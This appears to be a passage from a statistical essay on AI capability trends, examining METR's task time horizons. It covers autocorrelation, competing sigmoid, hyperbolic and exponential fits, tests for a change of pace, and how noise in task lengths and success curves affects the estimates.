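The estimates hardly change, but the second set of intervals is very wide, probably too wide for the six METR models. The calculation treats the fall from o3's 121 minutes to Claude Opus 4's 101 as a permanent loss of ability, when part of it may be measurement error that doesn't affect the next model. Developers can also go back to an older model or copy a rival when a new model disappoints, so bad luck should persist less than good luck.

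The Durbin-Watson statistic gives some evidence on whether a fixed trend or a random walk fits better. It is the sum of squared differences between successive residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. Independent errors give a value near 2, and errors that persist give a value near 0. The statistic averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's random walks. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) shows that standard F tests discriminate poorly between the two processes, while the Durbin-Watson statistic is a valuable guide. For the six METR models the statistic is 3.0, which if anything points away from a random walk, but six points are too few to settle the question.

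A random walk can also appear to change pace. Nelson and Kang (1981) found in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves apparent cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the series. In seven years of data, that would be a wave lasting almost six years, which an analyst could easily mistake for a slowdown followed by an acceleration.

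### Remedies, and what they can do with 10 to 30 points

**Correcting for autocorrelation.** The analyst can estimate the correlation between successive residuals and widen the standard error to match. The older Cochrane-Orcutt method multiplies each value by the estimated correlation, subtracts the result from the next value, and refits the line, and these steps can be repeated. Econometricians disagree about how well this works. McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that it brings rejection rates very close to their correct values in several typical cases, whereas Nelson and Kang found that it only partly removes the bias towards finding a trend over time. In a short series, the fitted line absorbs much of the slow wandering, so the estimated correlation is too low. With 15 points and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimate averages only about 0.25, which implies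 nine effective points instead of five.

**Testing the increments.** The analyst can test whether the average change from one model to the next is zero, instead of fitting a line. When Granger and Newbold did the equivalent for their random walks, by regressing changes on changes, false rejections fell from 76% to 8%. But if the data are really 15 points scattered independently around a line, the standard error from the increments is about six times that of the fitted line, and the test will miss most real trends. It also doesn't help with record-only data, because every step in a series of records is upwards. Granger and Newbold warned against treating differencing as a universal solution and suggested fitting both the levels and the changes, then interpreting the two together. For short AI trends, fitting both at least shows readers how much the interval depends on the assumption about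 errors.

*Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) presents a slope test that works whether the data follow a random walk or a line with noise. The test estimates how strongly deviations from the trend persist, and if the estimate is close to 1, the value for a random walk, sets it to exactly 1. It then uses this value to transform the data and tests the slope against the normal distribution. *Testing for flexible nonlinear trends with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron, Shintani and Yabu, 2017) extends the method to curved trends. These tests are only guaranteed to be valid for long series. With 15 points, the estimated persistence of a true random walk is typically well below 1, so the test can easily treat it as a line with noise. Such methods also assume regular observations, such as one per quarter, but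 AI companies release models irregularly.

Standard errors clustered by developer allow for any correlation among one developer's models and treat only the developers as independent. They need dozens of clusters to be reliable, but METR's 15 models come from three companies. If there were no real trend, three independent developers would still have a one in eight chance of all showing rising trends.

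Resampling individual models does not account for dependence between them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines to METR's frontier models and resamples the models 10,000 times to get bands for its projections. The paper accurately presents the bands as variation across the selected models, but drawing models one at a time treats them as independent. If neighbouring models' deviations from the line are correlated, the bands are too narrow, and more resamples won't widen them.

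Fitting each developer's trend separately is more informative. Epoch found that the training compute of top models grew fivefold a year at OpenAI (90% interval 3 to 10), fivefold at Google DeepMind (4 to 6), and sevenfold at Meta (5 to 10). This makes it unlikely that one company's habits produced the overall trend. The three results are not fully independent, however, because the companies compete with each other and draw on the same published research.

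## Can the data tell exponential growth from other shapes, or a steady pace from a faster one?

Horizons can double at a steady rate, double at an increasing rate, or approach a ceiling, and a test against "no trend" can give a tiny p-value in all three cases. To choose between these patterns, an analyst has to compare how well different curves fit. But a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits the data more closely, even if the extra parameters describe only noise.

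### Ways to compare two curves

The five invented systems from earlier had horizons whose base-2 logarithms were 1, 4, 4, 6 and 10, and the line 1 + 2t left a sum of squared residuals (SSR) of 4. Adding a squared term, which lets growth speed up, lowers the SSR to 2.86.

The line is a special case of the new curve, with the squared term set to zero. Statisticians call such curves nested and compare them with a likelihood-ratio test. A model's likelihood is the probability density it gives to the observed data. With normally distributed errors, the test statistic is

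$$LR = n \ln\frac{SSR_{\text{simple}}}{SSR_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the simpler curve is true and has one parameter fewer, the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples. Here it is 5 ln(4/2.86) = 1.68, with a p-value of 0.19. But five points is a very small sample, and the F test, which is exact for normal errors, gives a p-value of 0.47.

Two criteria also work for curves that aren't nested. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, and lower values are better:

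$$AIC = n \ln\frac{SSR}{n} + 2k, \qquad BIC = n \ln\frac{SSR}{n} + k \ln n$$

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, including the error variance. AIC is designed to pick the model that will best predict new data. BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data, and it penalises extra parameters more than AIC does when there are eight or more data points. For the five systems, AIC favours the line by 0.3 and BIC favours the curve by 0.07. Analysts usually treat differences below about 2 as weak evidence, so neither criterion clearly favours one model. AICc, a version of AIC for small samples, adds 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1) to correct it. The curve has four parameters, so with five points the denominator is zero and its AICc is undefined.

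Leave-one-out cross-validation tests how well a model predicts each point when fitted to the others. *Are LLMs not getting better?* used it on acceptance rates. For the five systems, the mean squared error is 2.4 for the line and 9.0 for the curve. The curve does worst when year 0 is left out, because the other four points happen to lie exactly on a parabola that puts year 0 at 6, when the true value is 1.

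These scores are comparable only if the curves predict the same quantity on the same scale. Two separate analyses of METR's data got this wrong.

### A sigmoid for METR's horizons

METR's method doesn't assume exponential growth when it estimates time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the estimates don't use release dates. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential afterwards and report an R-squared of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. Ge and colleagues quote 0.98. A straight line in minutes and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues also considered a sigmoid, but judged that with 12 models, extra parameters would probably cause overfitting rather than improve accuracy.

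METR says on its tracking page that a sigmoid is "a poor fit", because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It would be more accurate to say that the data can't determine the sigmoid's ceiling. The curve is

$$h(t) = \frac{H}{1+e^{-\delta(t-t_0)}}$$

where *H* is the ceiling and *t₀* is the inflection point, at which growth in minutes per year is fastest. Long before *t₀* the curve is practically an exponential. Measured in doublings, it falls below that exponential by −log₂(1 − h/H), which is 0.15 when the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, 0.32 at a fifth, and 1 at half. In the six-model example, individual models scattered around the line by 0.34 doublings. A coming plateau is therefore hard to see until the horizon has passed about a fifth of its ceiling.

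In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to 15 of METR's models and estimated that the inflection had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They wrote that Kwa and colleagues had placed a sigmoid's inflection far in the future, but the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper doesn't make that claim. It says that predicting when or if the horizon will level off is essentially impossible.

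The errors of 27 and 340 are in squared minutes, so the most recent models count for far more than the others. The table lists 11 of the 15 models, with their horizons on METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 November 2023 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 20 June 2024 | 18.2 |
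| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 29.0 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 109 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 |

If a curve predicts twice the true horizon for the first GPT-4, it adds 5.4², or 29, to the sum of squared errors. The same proportional mistake for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds 173², or 29,929, about a thousand times as much. A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can therefore miss the early models by large factors while barely increasing the sum of squared errors.

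METR's exponential was also at a disadvantage, because METR had fitted it to minimise errors in logarithms, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes. A third fit of theirs shows how much the fitting criterion matters. It multiplies an exponential by a second factor for reasoning ability, and is the same as METR's exponential when that factor has no effect. If they had fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, it could not have scored worse than METR's exponential. It did score worse, at 2,875, because they fitted it to the successes and failures on individual tasks and only then scored it in minutes.

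The comparison looks different when both curves are fitted to minimise the same error. The results below cover the 11 models in the table, with each curve refitted for each column.

| Curve | Mean squared error, minutes | Mean squared error, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 91 | 0.17 |
| Sigmoid with inflection on 6 June 2025 | 41 | 0.33 |

When error is measured in minutes, the sigmoid still fits better than the exponential, but by a factor of about two instead of twelve, and it has an extra parameter. When error is measured in doublings, the exponential fits better. If the inflection date is also free to vary in the second column, the fitted ceiling grows towards infinity, which turns the sigmoid back into an exponential.

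Even in minutes, the inflection date is very uncertain. An F test on the 11 models at the 5% level would not rule out a sigmoid with its inflection in April 2026 and a ceiling of about nine hours.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison of errors "not fair" because the fits minimised different things, and they call the comparison of METR's exponential with their two-factor sigmoid model "not rigorous" because their model has more parameters. Their stated aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. The title of the February version asked whether capabilities are increasing exponentially, but the conference version is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title claims more than the abstract, which still says that the goal is to highlight fragility.

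### What happened to the ceiling

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, since 1/(1 + e⁰) is one half. Ge and colleagues don't state their ceiling, but the models released on either side of their inflection date, 6 June 2025, were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. That implies a ceiling of roughly 190 to 220 minutes. Refitting the sigmoid to the 11 models gives 214 minutes, or just over three and a half hours.

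Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data. On the same set of tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, which is above the curve's ceiling of 214 minutes, although the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes easily includes the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, is harder to reconcile with the curve. The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. The enlarged set of tasks explains only part of the gap. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would still leave the ceiling below six hours.

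The sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 was wrong. A sigmoid with a higher ceiling is still possible, and will be as long as growth continues, because an analyst can fit a new one after every release.

The paper's other argument does not depend on that fit. It models overall capability as the product of a base model's ability and the gain from training it to reason, each following its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflections grows exponentially before the first inflection, keeps rising at a gradually falling rate until the last, and then levels off. On this view, steady growth requires a supply of new breakthroughs. Their fit of this two-factor model puts the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, and the resulting forecast stays close to METR's until early July 2026. The latest model on METR's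 chart, added in May 2026, is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the horizons can't yet test that forecast.

### A hyperbola with the same flaw

The same mistake had earlier supported the opposite conclusion, that growth was faster than exponential. After METR added GPT-5 in August 2025, an analyst on the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola:

$$h(t) = \frac{C}{(t_S - t)^q}$$

This curve becomes infinite at the date *t_S*. With q = 1, each doubling takes half the time left before that date. With q = 2, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential. The analyst suggested that AI might soon handle tasks of any length.

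A second analyst read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. When both were fitted to the horizons, the exponential's error dropped to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both were fitted to the logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction and added it to the original post.

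The version with q = 1 predicted an infinite horizon on 6 November 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, had a horizon of about five hours.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that succeeds at least half the time on every task human experts can complete has an infinite 50% horizon by definition. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that horizons could become infinite even if other measures of intelligence do not, and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. One example is a curve whose logarithm is a parabola.

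### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, avoids comparing fits made on different scales by fitting one model to all the task results at once. In this model, the chance of success depends on the AI system's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, but also varies between tasks of the same length. The analysis tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A linear trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic trend means the horizon's growth rate keeps rising. A power law allows ability growth to speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend has a ceiling.

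It scores the four shapes by expected log predictive density, estimated by adding up the log probabilities that each fitted shape gives to observations left out of the fit. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, or about 3 when the data include METR's older models. With 228 tasks and more than ten AI systems, the data contain over 2,000 combinations of task and system, so 6 points is less than 0.003 per combination.

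The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean dates at which each trend reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The forecasting group AI Futures associates the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, so under the model each date has a 95% probability of falling within its range.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
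| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its own trend were the right one, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which trend to use. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the human completion times as exact, a limitation noted in the analysis.

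The reanalysis also made a Bayesian fit of a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's earlier beliefs, and updates it with the data. The distribution for the singularity's date barely changed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

The near-equal scores are not strong evidence that the shapes are equally plausible if the observations left out are single task results, because an AI system's other results already give a fairly precise estimate of its ability, whatever the trend. Leaving out whole systems, particularly the newest ones, would test the trend better. A member of METR's team replied that the older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour the linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law. The refit with those data did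 not distinguish between the shapes, although it showed a kink that a single smooth trend fitted poorly.

### Has the pace changed?

METR's January 2026 update gives separate doubling times for data since 2019, 2023 and 2024. The doubling time since 2019 for the enlarged set of tasks still uses the original estimates for the three models from before 2023.

| Data since | Original 170 tasks (days) | Enlarged set of 228 tasks (days) |
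|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

In the last column, horizons grow 3.6-fold a year on the data since 2019, 6.9-fold since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* cited the update as confirmation that growth had risen from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets.

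The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Its three windows overlap, so they are not independent measurements, and METR gives no interval for the figures since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and said they could not tell whether the faster pace was noise. Changing the tasks was also enough to shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly by lowering the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

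Epoch AI also finds a speed-up in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has grown 90% faster since April 2024. The accompanying newsletter, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, gives the rates as about 8 points a year before and 15 after, and warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain. The same analysis finds a smaller and later speed-up in METR's horizons, of 40% in October 2024. METR's own doubling times imply a larger speed-up. They are 196.5 days since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024, so the pace since 2024 was 122% faster than the average since 2019.

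Two later results bear on whether progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the frontier of its index had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That describes a single increase in pace, with no acceleration since. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. The estimate draws partly on unreleased models, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

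### A break date chosen from the data

Suppose an analyst suspects that the pace changed on a particular date in 2024, and had a reason to pick that date before looking at the scores. The analyst can then add a term that lets the line's slope change on that date, and use a likelihood-ratio or F test to compare the fits with and without the term.

People usually look at the chart, see where it bends, and test for a change in trend at that date. The standard threshold is then too low, because they have in effect tested every possible date and kept the largest result. Nine independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

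The statistician Robert Davies described the underlying problem in 1977. The 3.84 threshold assumes that every parameter has a true value when the null hypothesis holds. If the pace never changed, there is no true break date, and every date describes the same straight line. The largest statistic over all dates then follows a different distribution, which the economist Donald Andrews tabulated in 1993. The 5% thresholds below are for large samples, when the search covers the middle 70% of the data.

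| What may change at the break | Date fixed in advance | Date chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | 3.84 | 8.85 |
| Two coefficients | 5.99 | 11.79 |

Bruce Hansen, another economist, published formulas in 1997 that turn such statistics into approximate p-values. Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide for capability trends, because they assume that the explanatory variable doesn't trend, and release dates always increase. Hansen later proposed a bootstrap that keeps the observed values of the explanatory variable. An analyst can also use the actual release dates to simulate many series with no break, search each one for its best break, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

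For the 11 horizons tabulated above, the best date for a change of slope on the log scale is May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out. The doubling time is about 350 days before that date and 134 days after it. The F statistic is 19.1, far above the ordinary threshold of 5.3, and the ordinary p-value is 0.002.

We can correct for the search by multiplying that p-value by the number of candidate dates. This is the Bonferroni correction, which tends to overstate the p-value. If the slope may change at any release date except the first and last, there are nine candidates. The threshold then rises to about 14 and the corrected p-value is 0.02, so the change of pace is still significant by this test.

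This result depends heavily on one model, GPT-4o, whose horizon lies a full doubling below the straight line. Without GPT-4o, the corrected p-value is 0.07. The calculation also treats the models as independent and doesn't account for how METR chose which ones to include. These data favour a faster pace since 2024, but not decisively.

Epoch AI's two dates, April and October 2024, also come from analyses of when the pace changed, so an ordinary p-value for either break would be too small. Another Epoch AI analysis depends less on a date because it compares types of model. It scored several candidate curves on data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, including METR's horizons. For those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend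 two to three times as steep. But nearly all the reasoning models came out after nearly all the early non-reasoning ones, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same period.

### A sudden change or a gradual one

A test for a break will often reject a steady pace even when the acceleration was gradual, because gradual acceleration also makes a straight line fit badly. Rejecting a steady pace therefore doesn't show that the pace changed suddenly.

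For the 11 models, a straight line on the log scale leaves a sum of squared residuals of 1.90 squared doublings. A parabola, which represents gradual acceleration, leaves 1.02, and the line with a break leaves 0.56. The break fits best but uses the most parameters. The parabola has the best AICc, but the break is only 0.7 points behind it and the straight line 1.6, so AICc barely distinguishes between the three.

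More data would help only slowly. If the pace jumped from two doublings a year to four halfway through a four-year series, the closest parabola would differ from the true curve by a root mean square of only 0.14 doublings. With a scatter of 0.34 doublings per model, an analyst who already knew the date of the jump would need about 44 evenly spaced models to have an 80% chance of rejecting the parabola at the 5% level. Ge and colleagues had 15 models covering almost seven years.

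The two curves diverge quickly beyond the data. The broken line continues at four doublings a year, while the parabola is already rising by almost five doublings a year at the end of the series and keeps accelerating. Two years later, their predicted horizons differ by a factor of about 15.

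## How does error in the measured scores affect the trend and its interval?

Each time horizon is an estimate read off a logistic curve, but the comparisons of growth curves treated it as exact, and so does METR when it fits the trend line. How errors in the horizons affect the trend line depends on whether different AIs share those errors.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR's tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. An AI that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so ten tasks from one family carry less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which makes a family of four count as two tasks.

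Its bootstrap follows the same structure. To make one artificial data set, Kwa and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts in the same way.

They then refit the horizons and the line. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the doubling times is the interval.

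Resampling only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because an AI's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a task succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, with success rates given by a logistic curve, the figure would be about 60%. For a task on which the curve gives a 50% chance, eight independent attempts would all agree less than 1% of the time. An AI can usually either do a task or not, so a ninth attempt at a task adds little information compared with an attempt at a new task.

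The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled and how the attempts turned out, but every redraw keeps the same human times, type of curve and AIs. A redraw also can't contain a task unlike any in the suite, such as one longer than 30 hours.

### Private error and shared error

We can write an AI's estimated horizon as

$$\log_2 \hat{h}_j = \log_2 h_j + g_j + e_j$$

where *e* is error private to that AI and *g* is error that it shares with others because they all attempted the same tasks.

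Measurement error that affects each score separately scatters the points around the trend line. The standard error of the slope already accounts for this scatter because it is calculated from the size of the residuals.

Error shared by all the scores is harder to see. If METR's tasks happened to be easier for AIs than other tasks that take people as long, every measured horizon would be too long. If every horizon were too long by the same factor, the trend line would move up without changing its slope. Such a shift has fairly little effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all horizons would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

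Much of the error seems to be shared across the six METR models from the earlier example. Their individual 95% intervals are 1.4 to 2.1 doublings wide, so their standard errors are about 0.36 to 0.54 doublings. If all this error were independent between models, the points should scatter around the trend line by about that much even if the true horizons lay exactly on it. They scatter by only 0.34 doublings, although with six models the difference could be chance.

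Error shared between models also affects comparisons between them. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that the intervals for GPT-4 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model is obviously more capable. A METR employee replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both models' horizons, so their intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is clear.

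How much this helps depends on the correlation. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between two AIs' success rates across tasks. If the errors in their horizons had the same correlation, the interval for the difference would be about 21% narrower than if the errors were independent. This is consistent with Thomas Kwa's more cautious statement, in a note for METR, that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller".

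A shared error can also change the slope if it affects short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues encountered this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are estimates for engineers who already know the software a little. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. To check the estimates, METR timed its own contractors on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which it had counted as 3.9 minutes each. The contractors averaged 33 minutes on these, but their times on two tasks rated at one to four hours were close to the estimate.

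If the easy tasks take much longer than their labeled times, the weaker AIs' estimated horizons are too short and the trend is too steep. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. Separate intervals for each AI would not reveal this error, because they would all rely on the same wrong task lengths.

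### Few tasks at the lengths that matter

In 2025 the horizons of the best models were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post argued that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such topics, perhaps unintentionally.

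Shorter tasks don't make up for the shortage of long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of the 82 tasks under four minutes, which gives almost no information about whether its horizon is six hours or twelve. After METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

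A few tasks can still change an estimate substantially. In March 2026 the statistician Alexander Barry published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* for METR. When he removed METR's 34 public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry noted that the model is generally strong at this type of optimisation problem. This is private error, and more attempts would not reduce it because the model would probably keep succeeding at the same tasks.

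Barry considers the sample of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical method. The task sample often accounts for a factor of two in each direction, and the bootstrap intervals already include this uncertainty.

These objections weaken the estimate of any single horizon more than they weaken the long-run trend. In reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic curves with a deliberately crude alternative and still found exponential growth, with very large error bars. Another commenter estimated success rates using only tasks of similar length and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The horizon doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two barely changes the slope. The same error changes the slope much more over a few months, the period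 over which people compare new models.

### The choice of success curve

Barry also refitted the results with about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models were generally less sensitive to the choice of method, because those models' horizons are further from the longest tasks in the suite.

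The logistic curve predicts that a strong AI will almost never fail very short tasks, but AIs occasionally do. A failure to which the curve assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability greatly lowers the likelihood, so maximum likelihood favors a shallower curve that makes such failures more probable. The shallower curve falls to 80% success at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. Few long tasks are available to bring the curve back down at the long end.

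Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The changes improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, strongly enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so it also made the trend too steep. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

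The effect depends on the time window, as the six-model example shows. If the correction took the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5 and left the others unchanged, the doubling time for all six models would rise only from 153 to 156 days. Without GPT-4, it would rise from 118 to 136 days.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI predicted them best. Estimating a separate steepness for each AI, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than it removes.

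### Noise in the human times

Each task's horizontal position on the success curve is its length, which is also an estimate. For tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The geometric mean of four times would be within a factor of about 1.65 with 80% probability. But the lengths of 29% of the tasks are experts' estimates, and 80% of those are within a factor of about four of the true length.

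METR's estimates of task length are noisy. The tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the range. A strong AI that solves them gets a 50% horizon that is too long. The noise also mixes easier and harder tasks at each estimated length, which flattens the success curve and makes the 80% horizon too short.

To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He created 200 data sets at each of several levels of extra noise in the task lengths, refitted the horizon each time, and fitted a curve to the relation between noise and horizon. He then extended the curve back to zero total noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise variance multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57 on average, so removing the noise divides the estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes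 by 1.57.

| Success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon after correction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 7 hours 38 minutes | −36% |
| Logistic curve that never exceeds 99.5% | 7 hours 4 minutes | −37% |
| Logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI | 7 hours 51 minutes | −6% |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 6 hours 49 minutes | −39% |

The corrected horizons agree quite well, which suggests that noise in the human times caused much of the disagreement between curves. But they are still very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by between 0% and 150%, and Barry could not rule out any true correction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, capping every task length at eight hours, reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

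For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon, which is consistent with METR's earlier finding that random noise in human times has little effect on the long-run trend. A systematic error in the times for the longest tasks could still distort the recent part of the trend. Most long tasks have no human times. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry wrote that about five of the 30 longest tasks have them. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR consistently over- or underestimates how long the other long tasks take humans, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

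Even the direction of the error is unclear. Noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, but METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Kwa and colleagues think this second bias is greatest for long tasks and that they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

### An uneven scale

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could take any rising shape but had to be the same for all AIs. Their second model also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Like the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, this model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

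Under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting, both models predicted results on unseen task families better than the version of METR's method that uses one steepness for all AIs. The improvement came largely from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the second model's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AIs than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a person takes.

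Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it rises by only a quarter of a unit per doubling. If an AI's ability grows by 2 units a year, its horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, every six weeks from there to 32 minutes, and every six months after that. An analyst looking only at horizons would see progress speed up and then slow down, although ability grew at a constant rate.

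"Exponential growth" here describes ability measured in human working time. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Claude's horizon was about twice as long. A METR employee replied that this happens because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so scores that rise at a steady rate produce exponentially growing horizons. The growth is real on this scale, but an AI with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

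Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, after rescaling, almost match METR's published horizons on a log scale, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on these tasks better than it shows the horizon itself.

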